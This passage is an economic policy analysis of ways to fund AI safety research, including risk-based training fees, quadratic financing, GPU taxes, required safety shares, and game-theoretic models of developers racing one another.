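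Trout's precedent is the American scheme for nuclear power, in which the government based each plant's fee on its maximum power output, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout wants the AI fee to reflect risk, so it would depend on a model's *effective compute* (the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and on how likely experts think a disaster is at that level of compute.

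A government agency would put a cost on each kind of disaster and estimate the probabilities from a regular survey of experts. The survey would include developers, who know most about their own models but could save money by understating the risk. Trout proposes paying respondents under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest themselves. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers might agree to understate the risk for one another, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and pushing up its rivals' fees.

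Trout gives no amounts, but if experts estimated a 0.1% chance that a training run would lead to a $100 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. Halving the estimated chance would halve the fee for a similar run. Revenue would therefore rise with the estimated risk, but developers would pay only when they trained a new model. A developer whose existing model proved more dangerous than expected would owe nothing more until its next run.

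The scheme is neutral for the treasury only until a disaster happens. An ordinary insurer keeps premiums to pay claims, but Trout would spend the fees on research and other public programmes related to AI, so taxpayers would cover the damage. He replies that governments tend to pay after a major disaster anyway. If a disaster destroyed the government, nobody would pay claims, so for that risk the fee is a *Pigouvian tax*, a tax set to match the harm an activity does to other people.

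### How quadratic financing works

Safety research that helps one developer often helps its rivals, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Trout would use some of the fee revenue to overcome this. Developers and partner research institutes would propose projects, developers would fund the ones they chose, and the government would top up their contributions using a formula called *quadratic financing*. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl devised the formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for goods that many people share, such as open-source software.

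The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result:

project's total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

If three developers give $1 million each, the square roots of their contributions, measured in millions, add up to 3. Squaring that sum gives the project's total funding, $9 million. The developers supplied $3 million of that, so the top-up is $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million alone, squaring the square root gives $3 million, so there is no top-up.

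Suppose each of the three developers would gain 40 cents from another dollar of research. None would spend that dollar alone, although together they would gain $1.20. Under the formula, an extra dollar from any of them adds $3 to the project, and that $3 is worth $1.20 to the developer that gave the dollar. Each keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth a dollar to the three combined, which is the efficient level for the group.

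However, the formula counts only what the contributors gain, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to the public. Trout's fee is meant to close this gap by charging developers less when research lowers the estimated risk. But research that revealed an unnoticed danger would raise the fees, so developers would have a reason not to fund the tests most likely to find one.

Buterin and colleagues also show that every project gets too little money if contributors consider that they pay for the top-ups themselves, as developers would through their fees. This should matter less in Trout's scheme, because the agency would set fees by risk, so a developer could not lower its own fee by drawing fewer top-ups.

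### When the pool is too small

The top-ups grow quickly with the number of contributors. When five developers give equal amounts to a project, the formula requires a top-up of four times their combined contributions. If there isn't enough money, the usual solution is to scale down every top-up by the same factor. The table shows three projects that have each raised $3 million from developers and must share a pool of $3 million.

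| Contributions | Top-up under the formula | Top-up from the pool | Project's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of $1 million | $6 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Two of $1.5 million | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| One of $3 million | None | None | $3 million |

With top-ups cut to a third, an extra dollar from one of the three equal contributors adds about $1.67 to the project instead of $3. Since the developer gains 40 cents from each dollar of research, it gets back only 67 cents for its dollar and no longer gives.

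*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) found large shortages of matching funds at Gitcoin Grants, a platform that uses the quadratic funding formula to fund open-source software. By the end of a round in autumn 2020, the formula called for about 12 to 20 times the money available in the main categories, and in December it called for about 50 to 120 times. In the autumn round, people tended to give less as the shortage grew. Donors unexpectedly enlarged the main pools by 25% partway through that round, but this barely reduced the shortage, and contributors did not give more in response.

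More than 1,200 people contributed to the autumn round and nearly 5,000 to the December round. A handful of AI developers would create a much smaller shortage, but the sums could still be large. If five developers each put $800 million a year into shared projects, roughly what Anthropic's safety compute seems to have cost in early 2026, the government's top-ups would come to $16 billion a year. Much of that $800 million could pay for research the developers already planned to do, in which case the government would be topping up their existing budgets.

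A small pool also makes the division of money less efficient. Pasquini finds that the smaller the pool is relative to what the formula requires, the further the division is from the best one. Buterin and colleagues argue, however, that scaled-down top-ups still divide a limited budget about as well as possible.

### How contributors can exploit the formula

A developer that split its $3 million among three subsidiaries would turn a $3 million project into a $9 million one. Officials could probably prevent this by checking who owns each contributor, since few companies would take part.

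Collusion is harder to stop. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $1 million on a project that benefits only that developer. Neither would receive a top-up. But if each gives $500,000 to both projects, each project ends up with $2 million under the formula, half of it public money. The developers have spent no more than they planned, and the public has paid $2 million for research that benefits only them.

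Buterin and colleagues expect many such agreements to collapse because each party can gain by cheating. If one developer secretly put its whole $1 million into its own project while the other kept the bargain, the cheat's project would receive about $2.9 million and the other's only $500,000. But Pasquini points out that the victim can retaliate if the same people meet in repeated rounds. On Gitcoin, project teams reciprocated about a fifth of the contributions they received from other teams, though some of this may have been honest support. A few AI developers that met every year would find it easier to keep the bargain than thousands of strangers would.

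A smaller pool reduces the incentive to collude. If top-ups were cut to a third, each colluding project would gain about $333,000 instead of $1 million. Fines would help too, but payment records would look the same whether two developers were colluding or supporting each other's work because both needed the results. Requiring every funded project to publish its results, as the AI Futures Project suggests for safety compute, would make it harder to get public money for private research.

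### A fee for bringing developers together

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a charge that developers would choose to pay. It starts from a 2025 model by Tan of companies racing to release a very advanced AI system. In the model, once a project is valuable enough, a company releases it for fear that a rival will release one first. The project may have to be worth considerably more before release justifies the risk of disaster. Tan calls the range between these two values the "Suicide Region", where companies release a system even though they should expect to lose by it. Better safety research narrows the region and can eventually close it.

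Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that would pair developers that could gain by sharing chips, data or designs. It would charge each pair a fee, split equally between them, and spend nearly all of it on alignment research. Developers that met through the matchmaker might later deal directly to avoid the fee, so it would exclude any it caught doing this from future deals.

Cooperation would also speed up the race and leave less time for safety work. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the expected harm from the lost time:

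fee = years lost × increase in the chance of a safe release per year of waiting × cost of a disaster

Suppose a deal makes both developers' projects 1% more valuable, and their value would otherwise grow by about 50% a year. By Kapelko's formula, the deal shortens the wait before release by 0.04 years, or about two weeks. If a year of waiting raises the chance of a safe release by 7.4 percentage points, losing two weeks lowers it by about 0.3 points. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, the fee is $2.9 billion. These inputs are invented, and Kapelko says there is no accepted way to measure several of them.

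The fee does not always rise with the risk. The table uses the same deal and disaster, with an assumed five years of research before release, and varies only how fast safety research progresses.

| Progress in safety research | Chance of an unsafe release | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90% | $0.7 billion |
| Moderate | 37% | $2.9 billion |
| Fast | 5% | $1.2 billion |

When safety research is slow, losing two weeks of it does little harm, because little would have been achieved in that time. The matchmaker would collect the least in the most dangerous of these three cases. Kapelko also argues that the fee would grow as developers became more valuable, but his formula does not include their value.

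Developers would pay only if the deal was worth more to them than the fee. If each project were worth $1 trillion, a 1% gain would bring the two developers $20 billion, far more than the $2.9 billion fee. But if the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the fee would be $29 billion and they would refuse. The fee would then prevent a harmful deal but raise nothing for research.

### When the research also helps capabilities

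The plan depends on capability spillover. If the matchmaker's grants also made models more able, the deals would speed up the race and so would the research that was supposed to compensate for them. Kapelko calculates the largest spillover at which the plan can still work:

critical spillover = B ÷ (B + C)

B is how much the money would help if all of it went to safety, and C is how much it would hurt if all of it leaked into capabilities. If B and C are equal, the plan does more good than harm as long as less than 50% of the money leaks. If C is four times B, the limit is 20%. B is larger when release is still far off, so he wants the matchmaker to start early.

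Enough deals would let safety research close the dangerous region before the leading developer reached it, but only if spillover is below the limit. A stricter version of the calculation lets safety knowledge build up gradually. In that version, when there are already very many deals, quadrupling them halves the time that safety research needs, but with any spillover it also cuts the time available to about a quarter. Adding deals therefore eventually does harm even when the spillover is small.

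Kapelko would fund only projects with low measured spillover, meaning a low correlation between a project's results and models' general abilities. A correlation of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of the money goes toward improving those abilities. He also admits that some spillover would remain whatever the matchmaker did. For example, researchers still disagree about how much a given result in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, helps safety.

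He argues that existing safety funding also has spillovers, which donors don't measure, and that at worst the matchmaker would fund a similar mix of projects. This comparison leaves out the deals, since a charity that funds a project with some spillover does not also help two developers pool their chips. If the safety research funded by the fee did not make up for the faster race, the matchmaker would leave people worse off than the present system does, even if it funded the same projects.

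### How much spending Jones thinks is justified

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of one life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head.

The amount worth spending also depends on whether spending works. Jones first makes a cautious estimate by multiplying three numbers:

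0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The calculation assumes that a 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by 180 suggests spending about 1.8% of national output a year.

Jones's full model gives a higher figure. In the main case, spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's output would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

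The 8.1% is an average of the best spending levels across scenarios in which the planner knows how dangerous AI is and how well spending works. A government that knew neither would have to choose a single budget, and the best one could be higher or lower. The estimate also covers any way of reducing the risk. Jones compares it with the 4% of output that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly in lost economic activity. Some of the 8.1% could likewise go to delaying AI, which might be a better use of it than research if there were too few good projects.

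Jones makes a stronger case for a smaller increase. In slides from August 2025, he calls spending a third of 1% of output, or $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model and also concludes that the world spends far too little on safety, since present spending is close to zero as a share of output. But $100 billion a year is more than a hundred times the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety compute, and Jones's model does not show how quickly anyone could spend it well.

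### Whether a tax on GPUs should pay for it

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He does not propose a rate or design. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones sees the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not make it safer. A tax on every developer would at least not put the first one to slow down at a disadvantage.

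Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. If half of that went on GPUs, and the companies bought as many chips as before, a tax of about 28% would raise $100 billion. A GPU tax could also raise 1% of American output, the low end of Jones's range, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion, but the rate would have to be about 86%. It could not pay for Jones's average of 8.1%, which would be about $2.5 trillion, more than three times the companies' total capital spending.

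Revenue would rise with the number of chips sold, which is only loosely related to risk. A chip used for weather forecasting would be taxed as much as one used to train a dangerous model. Better algorithms could make models more dangerous without raising more tax, whereas Trout's measure, effective compute, would account for such improvements. Safety researchers use GPUs too, so without an exemption the tax would raise the cost of the work it funds.

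*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, a newsletter article by an economist, objects that taxes on compute reduce output, much as tariffs do. The article credits Korinek and Lockwood with distinguishing a tax on chips from a tax on their use. Taxing use would let officials charge more for training than for running a harmless service, but they would need to know what each chip was doing. The objection about lost output is strong for harmless uses of AI, but some lost output may be worth accepting for uses that endanger other people.

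### Who would pay in the end

A company that pays a charge may pass the cost on. Neither Trout nor Jones works out who would ultimately bear it, but the type of charge gives some indication.

Trout's fee is due when a developer trains a model, and it does not grow with sales. A developer that already charges its most profitable price would gain nothing by raising it, so the owners would probably bear the fee at first. At a company that loses money, as Anthropic did in 2025, investors would have to supply more cash. Customers would later pay higher prices if fewer companies could afford to train large models and competition weakened. Staff would lose out if developers cancelled training runs and needed fewer people. Developers would get some of the money back as research they could use.

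A GPU tax raises the cost of every answer a model gives, so developers would probably pass more of it on to customers. The chip maker would bear part of the tax if it had to cut prices to keep selling. Developers would also bear part, because customers use models less when prices rise. Staff could lose or gain, because more expensive chips leave less money for salaries but also encourage developers to use people instead of computing power.

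Developers would pay Kapelko's fee out of their gains from the deal, so their owners should still profit. The public would bear the extra danger from a faster race and depend on the research to offset it. Kapelko would let the participants vote on the fee and the grants, either directly or by delegating their votes to experts. Developers could then vote for a fee too low to cover the harm.

### What happens when the charge works

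Suppose developers carry out ten large training runs a year and pay Trout's fee of $100 million on each, for a total of $1 billion. If research then halves the estimated risk, the fee falls to $50 million, and if developers also cancel four runs to avoid paying it, revenue falls to $300 million. The need for research also falls, but by less than 70%, because models from earlier years are still in use and developing a test costs the same however many models it will be used on. Trout also wants the scheme to expire or shift more responsibility to developers over time, which would end this funding whether or not the research was finished.

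A fee large enough to cover the risk of extinction might raise no money. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.01% chance of killing every American has an expected cost of about $340 billion. A developer would owe that amount for a single training run, and it is nearly half of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2026. Developers would stop training such models in the United States, which might be the right result, but safety research would then need another source of money.

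The GPU tax has a milder version of the same problem. If a 28% tax led the four companies to buy a fifth fewer chips, it would raise $80 billion instead of $100 billion. Kapelko's fee would fall as safety research succeeded, so he suggests keeping it fixed and accepting that the fund may later have more than it needs. But if developers stopped making deals, even a fixed fee would raise nothing, and each developer would continue the race alone.

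The FDA avoids this problem by setting the total it will collect in fees first, then its rates. If a safety agency did the same, it would have to charge more per training run as the number of runs fell, which could drive even more of them away. It could instead save part of the revenue from the early years, when training runs were common and the estimated risk was high. That would mean spending less on research at the start, when Gan's model suggests research does the most good.

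## How a profit-seeking firm responds when it has to pay

Most schemes that redirect money assume the payer's total spending stays the same. That is usually close to true for a government agency, but not for a firm. A firm keeps buying research as long as it expects another dollar of research to bring in more than a dollar, so a rule that changes the cost of research will usually change how much the firm buys.

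### What a required share does to the price of research

Suppose a law makes a developer spend a share θ of its research budget on safety research. Only 1 − θ of each dollar is then left for capability research, so the developer has to budget more than a dollar for each dollar's worth:

price of one unit of capability research = 1 ÷ (1 − θ)

Under a one-third rule, each dollar of capability research costs the developer $1.50, because it must also spend 50 cents on safety research. The rule works like a 50% tax on capability research, with the developer spending the revenue on safety.

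How far the developer cuts back depends on its *price elasticity of demand*, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which it buys less when the price rises by 1%. Take a firm that would spend 100 units on capability research and nothing on safety if there were no rule. If its elasticity is the same at every price, then:

capability research = 100 × (1 − θ)^ε

total research budget = 100 × (1 − θ)^(ε − 1)

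The table shows the result of a one-third rule.

| Elasticity | Capability research | Safety research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.6 | 40.8 | 122.5 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |

The rule leaves the firm's total spending unchanged only when the elasticity is 1. A firm with a lower elasticity spends more in total, and one with a higher elasticity cuts its whole research programme, including safety research. All three firms comply with the rule, but the one with an elasticity of 0.5 does nearly twice as much safety research as the one with an elasticity of 2.

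These figures are illustrative, and none of the models discussed here measures the elasticity for a real developer. The elasticity depends on how quickly the gains from research diminish. If the firm's gains grow with the square root of its capability research, the elasticity is 2. If every doubling of research adds the same gain, it is 1. If the gains approach a ceiling, it can be lower still. Gan cites estimates of how customers respond to prices, but these don't measure how developers value research.

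Even a budget-neutral rule has an opportunity cost for the firm. When each doubling of capability research adds the same gain, the firm with an elasticity of 1 still spends 100 units but gives up a third of its capability research, which lowers its expected gains by about 41 units. This loss is larger than the 33.3 units that go to safety.

A higher required share can also produce less safety research. At an elasticity of 2, a share of 50% yields 25 units of safety research, the maximum. A share of 80% yields only 16, because the firm's total falls to 20. For any elasticity ε above 1, safety spending peaks when the required share is 1 ÷ ε.

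The total may stay fixed for a while even at a firm that will later change it. A developer that has contracted for two years of chips can divide them differently but can't easily return them. Gan's model of a single laboratory assumes a committed stock of compute, which is reasonable over a period like that. A regulator who checked a required share after one year might therefore find it budget-neutral, but the developer might then order fewer chips, or more, when its contracts came up for renewal.

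### When safety research earns money or already exists

The firm in the example got nothing back from safety research and did none before the rule. Suppose instead that it recovers half of its safety spending through higher revenue or lower costs. The 50 cents of safety research required with each dollar of capability research then has a net cost of 25 cents, so the effective price of a dollar of capability research is $1.25. If safety research returned more than it cost, the firm would do it without a rule.

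A firm that already does some safety research responds differently. If it does a fixed 10 units however much capability research it does, those units count towards its quota, but each further unit of capability research still costs $1.50. If its safety research grows with its capability research, perhaps because it tests every new model before selling it, it was already paying $1.10 per unit of capability research, so the rule raises the price by 36% instead of 50%.

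| Firm with an elasticity of 1 | Total before | Capability research after | Safety research after | Total after | Added safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does no safety research | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Recovers half the cost of safety research | 100 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Already does a fixed 10 units | 110 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 | 23.3 |
| Already does 10 units per 100 of capability research | 110 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 110 | 26.7 |

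So an elasticity of 1 does not guarantee a constant total. The firm that recovers half its safety costs would keep its total at 100 only if its elasticity were about 1.8, and the firm with a fixed 10 units would keep its total at 110 only if its elasticity were about 0.77.

The rule also adds less safety research when the firm already does some, as the last column shows. Economists found similar offsetting with lottery money for schools, but the firm can also change its total spending.

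### Relabelling

A firm can meet a required share more cheaply by relabelling some of its capability research as safety research. Suppose a fifth of it could pass. Under the one-third rule, a firm with an elasticity of 1 and a budget of 100 would then do 83.3 units of capability research and label 16.7 of them as safety. It would need only 16.7 units of real safety research to report the required third, half of what the rule would produce without relabelling. If the firm could relabel a third of its capability research, the rule would produce no real safety research.

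This is hard to detect because compute is fungible. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute to investors as "a single, fungible pool", which the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. An auditor can tell from usage records that a job ran on certain chips, but not whether the engineer who started it was mainly trying to make the model safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named for the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, weighting the benchmarks to capture most of the differences between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their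 ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
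| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore expect to improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer would have to work on it separately. Ren and colleagues found the results hard to predict by argument alone. For example, two ways of scoring calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 20.1% and 95.5%.

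They also give an example of the problem. Google DeepMind reported results on one set of questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a measure of safety. But those questions exist mainly as a comparison for the ones that test bias, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

This evidence is about tests and does not show that any developer relabelled its spending. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed. A high correlation means that a better score is poor evidence of extra safety research. The subject may still be important, since a model that repeats misconceptions can do harm whatever the reason. A low correlation may come from a bad test.

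Kapelko later used this correlation in the accounts of his proposed research fund. Under his formula, if a project's correlation is ρ, a share 1 − ρ of its grant counts as safety spending and ρ as capabilities spending. If a project had the same correlation as TruthfulQA, only about 19% of its grant would count as safety. The formula requires ρ to be between 0 and 1, so it can't be applied to a project on sycophancy, where the correlation is negative. An auditor could still use correlations to choose which projects to examine closely.

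### Spillover

Capability spillover from safety research can weaken a required share even when all research is labeled accurately. The AI Futures Project assumes that a unit of safety research advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. At that rate and an elasticity of 1, the firm still spends 66.7 units on capability research and 33.3 on safety, but its capabilities advance as if it had spent 73.3 units on capability research.

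Spillover also makes the rule cheaper for the firm, so the firm may be willing to spend more on safety. But a firm that can choose its own safety projects has a reason to choose those with the most spillover. If the safety research helped capabilities as much as ordinary capability research did, the rule would not slow capability progress at all. The rule could still make models safer, as long as the safety benefits were real.

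Under a required share, Anthropic's practice of counting work as capability research when it helps safety and capabilities equally would limit this. It would also give researchers a reason to avoid projects that help both, including some that might greatly reduce risk.

### What happens when firms race

The examples so far have involved a single firm. Real developers also care about being ahead of one another, and economists have built several models of this competition. The models differ in which total they hold fixed.

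Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competing firms choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' performance. If a disaster happens, nobody wins and every firm bears a cost. Safety depends on both uses of compute:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−g)

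A and B are constants. The exponent g measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Jensen and colleagues write g as θ, but it is unrelated to the required share above. They call the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one a *safety tax*.

The main result is that, when the firms are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only if g is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both one half, so the threshold is 1. If g is 2, doubling all of a firm's compute multiplies safety by about 0.71, so a higher price helps by holding performance back. If g is one half, the same doubling multiplies safety by about 1.19, so a higher price does harm because firms also buy less compute for safety.

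A GPU tax could therefore make AI more dangerous before anyone spent the revenue. Requiring firms to spend a share of their research budget on safety avoids that problem, because it raises only the price of capability research.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising one firm's compute. A large enough subsidy can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies can backfire. If a funder helps the more cautious of two firms, the other may neglect safety to keep up, and the cautious firm may not be able to offset the added risk. Free compute that a developer can use for anything is therefore a risky way to pay for safety.

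The researchers found these results numerically and checked them at many parameter values, but did not prove them. In their model, compute is the only input, firms cannot leave the race, and the value of winning does not depend on how good the winning system is. They also had much less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the whole industry's resources fixed and lets firms divide them between speed and safety. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. This makes catastrophe more likely if one of the firms succeeds in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as people across most kinds of thinking.

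In their model, a firm expects to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so each may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also raises the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. A scheme that insisted on funding safety without new money would give up that benefit. A regulator would have to work out the critical number for the real industry.

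In Gan's racing model, each laboratory has its own growing supply of compute and chooses how much to use for capability research. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have built.

A laboratory slows down only if another month of delay reduces the total danger by enough. Gan measures the reduction in cumulative hazard, where 1% means 0.01. Three laboratories acting together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%, which just offsets receiving their profits later. A laboratory racing the others would require 8.3%, partly because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, but mostly because it risks losing the prize.

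Gan then requires every laboratory to use more of its compute for safety research.

| Required safety share | Capability research | Left for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | None | 53.6% |

Better safety makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories speed up, which offsets some of the benefit. In a related test, Gan made safety research 25% more productive. This would have cut the probability of catastrophe to 63% if the laboratories had kept their old pace. Instead, they raised capability research to 61% of compute, and the probability fell only to 66%.

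In the bottom row of the table, the laboratories unrealistically serve no customers, because their payoff excludes customer revenue during the race. A real firm would lose the income that pays for its chips, so it would probably respond less strongly. The response also depends on what the required share is measured against. Gan's share applies to all compute, so a laboratory that does more capability research does not have to do more safety research, whereas the one-third rule in the earlier examples applies to the research budget and therefore discourages each further unit of capability research.

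Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put 50% of their compute into capability research. The present pace is therefore an input to the model rather than a prediction. No strength of contest would reproduce that pace if the race would take less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%. The results also depend on the number of competitors. Two laboratories would put 11% of their compute into capability research, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows.

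*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also suggests that better-funded safety research might not end a race by itself. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety. Constant racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop. But racing is not inevitable in the model, because the threat of a future race can also lead the firms to hold back now.

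### Why a firm might pay anyway

Some theorists expect firms to spend as little on safety as they can. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety as an "alignment tax" that slows development, and cites laboratories that closed their safety teams as evidence that developers are minimising this tax. The closures are weak evidence, because the companies may have moved the work elsewhere. Developers also do some safety research that no law requires, for several possible reasons.

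Liability can make safety research profitable. Suppose a $20 million programme would halve a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $10 billion. It would reduce the expected damages by $50 million, so a firm that had to pay them in full would fund it. A firm with only $2 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million, so it would not fund the programme. Liability therefore works best for accidents whose damages a developer could pay in full.

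Liability can also change a race between companies. In Tan's model, as Kapelko explains it, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so fear of one gives neither a reason to let the other go first. If the law made only the company that released the dangerous system pay, a company could avoid paying by waiting.

Customers may pay for safety when they can see it and benefit from it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are safe as well as capable. Business customers have similar reasons to want a model that does not leak their data or delete their files. They have less reason to pay extra for research that lowers a small risk to everyone, since they would get the same protection if only other customers paid.

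Staff can judge a company's safety work better than customers can, and some may refuse to work for a firm that neglects it. If a safety budget helps a developer keep scarce researchers, easier hiring offsets part of its cost. But a promise to spend can have the same effect for a time, as OpenAI's pledge of compute apparently did.

Firms may also accept a cost more readily if their rivals must bear it too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

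A simple contest shows how much a common rule is worth to firms. Two firms compete for a prize of 400 units, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability research. With no rule, each does best by spending 100 units. The table shows what happens when a one-third safety rule applies to one firm or to both.

| | Capability research | Safety research | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
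|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, each firm | 100 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| Rule on one firm: that firm | 64 | 32 | 40% | 64 |
| Rule on one firm: its rival | 96 | 0 | 60% | 144 |
| Rule on both, each firm | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50% | 100 |

If the rule applies to only one firm, that firm loses more than a third of its expected profit. If it applies to both, neither loses anything, because much of each firm's research only cancelled out the other's. Each firm's total spending also stays at 100, so a common rule is budget-neutral in this example. The example exaggerates how well the firms do under a common rule, because it keeps the prize the same size however little research they do. If better models were also worth more, both firms would lose something under a common rule, though less than a firm that was subject to the rule alone.

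This is a reason to take developers' calls for regulation seriously without assuming that the developers are generous. UChicago Harris reports the same conclusion from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which shared constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The models differ on what one firm can achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a competitor credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is relative to what the laboratories would keep anyway. When one of the three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three slowed by the same amount, it would fall to about 6%.

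A common rule also depends on each firm knowing what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that choose when to stop development permanently. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both always stop before a certain point. If each learns this only after a delay, each prefers to wait for the other, and both may continue until a disaster occurs. Neither firm stops if each thinks the other will probably never stop.

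In Gan's model, faster monitoring helps a firm prove that it has stopped, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The model has no safety budgets, and firms that stop can never restart. It still suggests that a rule on safety shares would need quick, believable reports about every competitor, including foreign ones that a national law may not cover. Developers that agreed on shares among themselves might also face antitrust questions. Gan thinks his results support treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but the results do not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

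### The earlier cases by payer

The table sorts the schemes from earlier sections by who gives something up, whether that payer's total budget is fixed, and who outside the payer checks the spending.

| Scheme | Who gives something up | Is the payer's total fixed? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for CAISI from NIST's laboratory account | NIST's other research | Yes, once Congress sets it | Congress approves the spending plan |
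| UK AI Security Institute | Other uses of DSIT's research budget | Yes, for each settlement | Published allocations, which DSIT can change |
| 5% of the genome budget | Genome scientists | Yes, Congress sets it | A legal minimum, with exceptions certified to Congress |
| Drug review fees | Drug makers | No, but a legal formula sets what FDA collects | Reports to Congress and minimum levels of public spending |
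| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Other users of its compute | No | None |
| One third of research budgets | Other AI research | No for developers, usually yes for public funders | None proposed |
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Mainly capability research | No | Auditors inside each company |
| Gujarat's statewide audit scheme | Polluting plants | No, but the scheme fixes the audit fee | Second teams repeat some checks |
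| AI Assessment Fund | Developers and charities | No | The fund chooses assessors, but companies work out their own contributions |
| Illinois audits | Developers | No | An auditor that the developer chooses |
| Trout's fee on training runs | Developers | No, they can cancel runs | A government agency sets the fee |
| GPU tax | Chip buyers and makers | No, buyers can order fewer chips | Jones proposes no design |
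| Kapelko's matchmaker fee | Developers that make deals | No, they can refuse deals | The matchmaker, although developers could vote on the fee |

Among the payers, only public bodies have fixed total budgets. In their schemes, the main uncertainty is the value of what the agency gave up to pay for the research. When a developer pays, its total budget can change too. The schemes that rely on voluntary promises also have the weakest outside checks.

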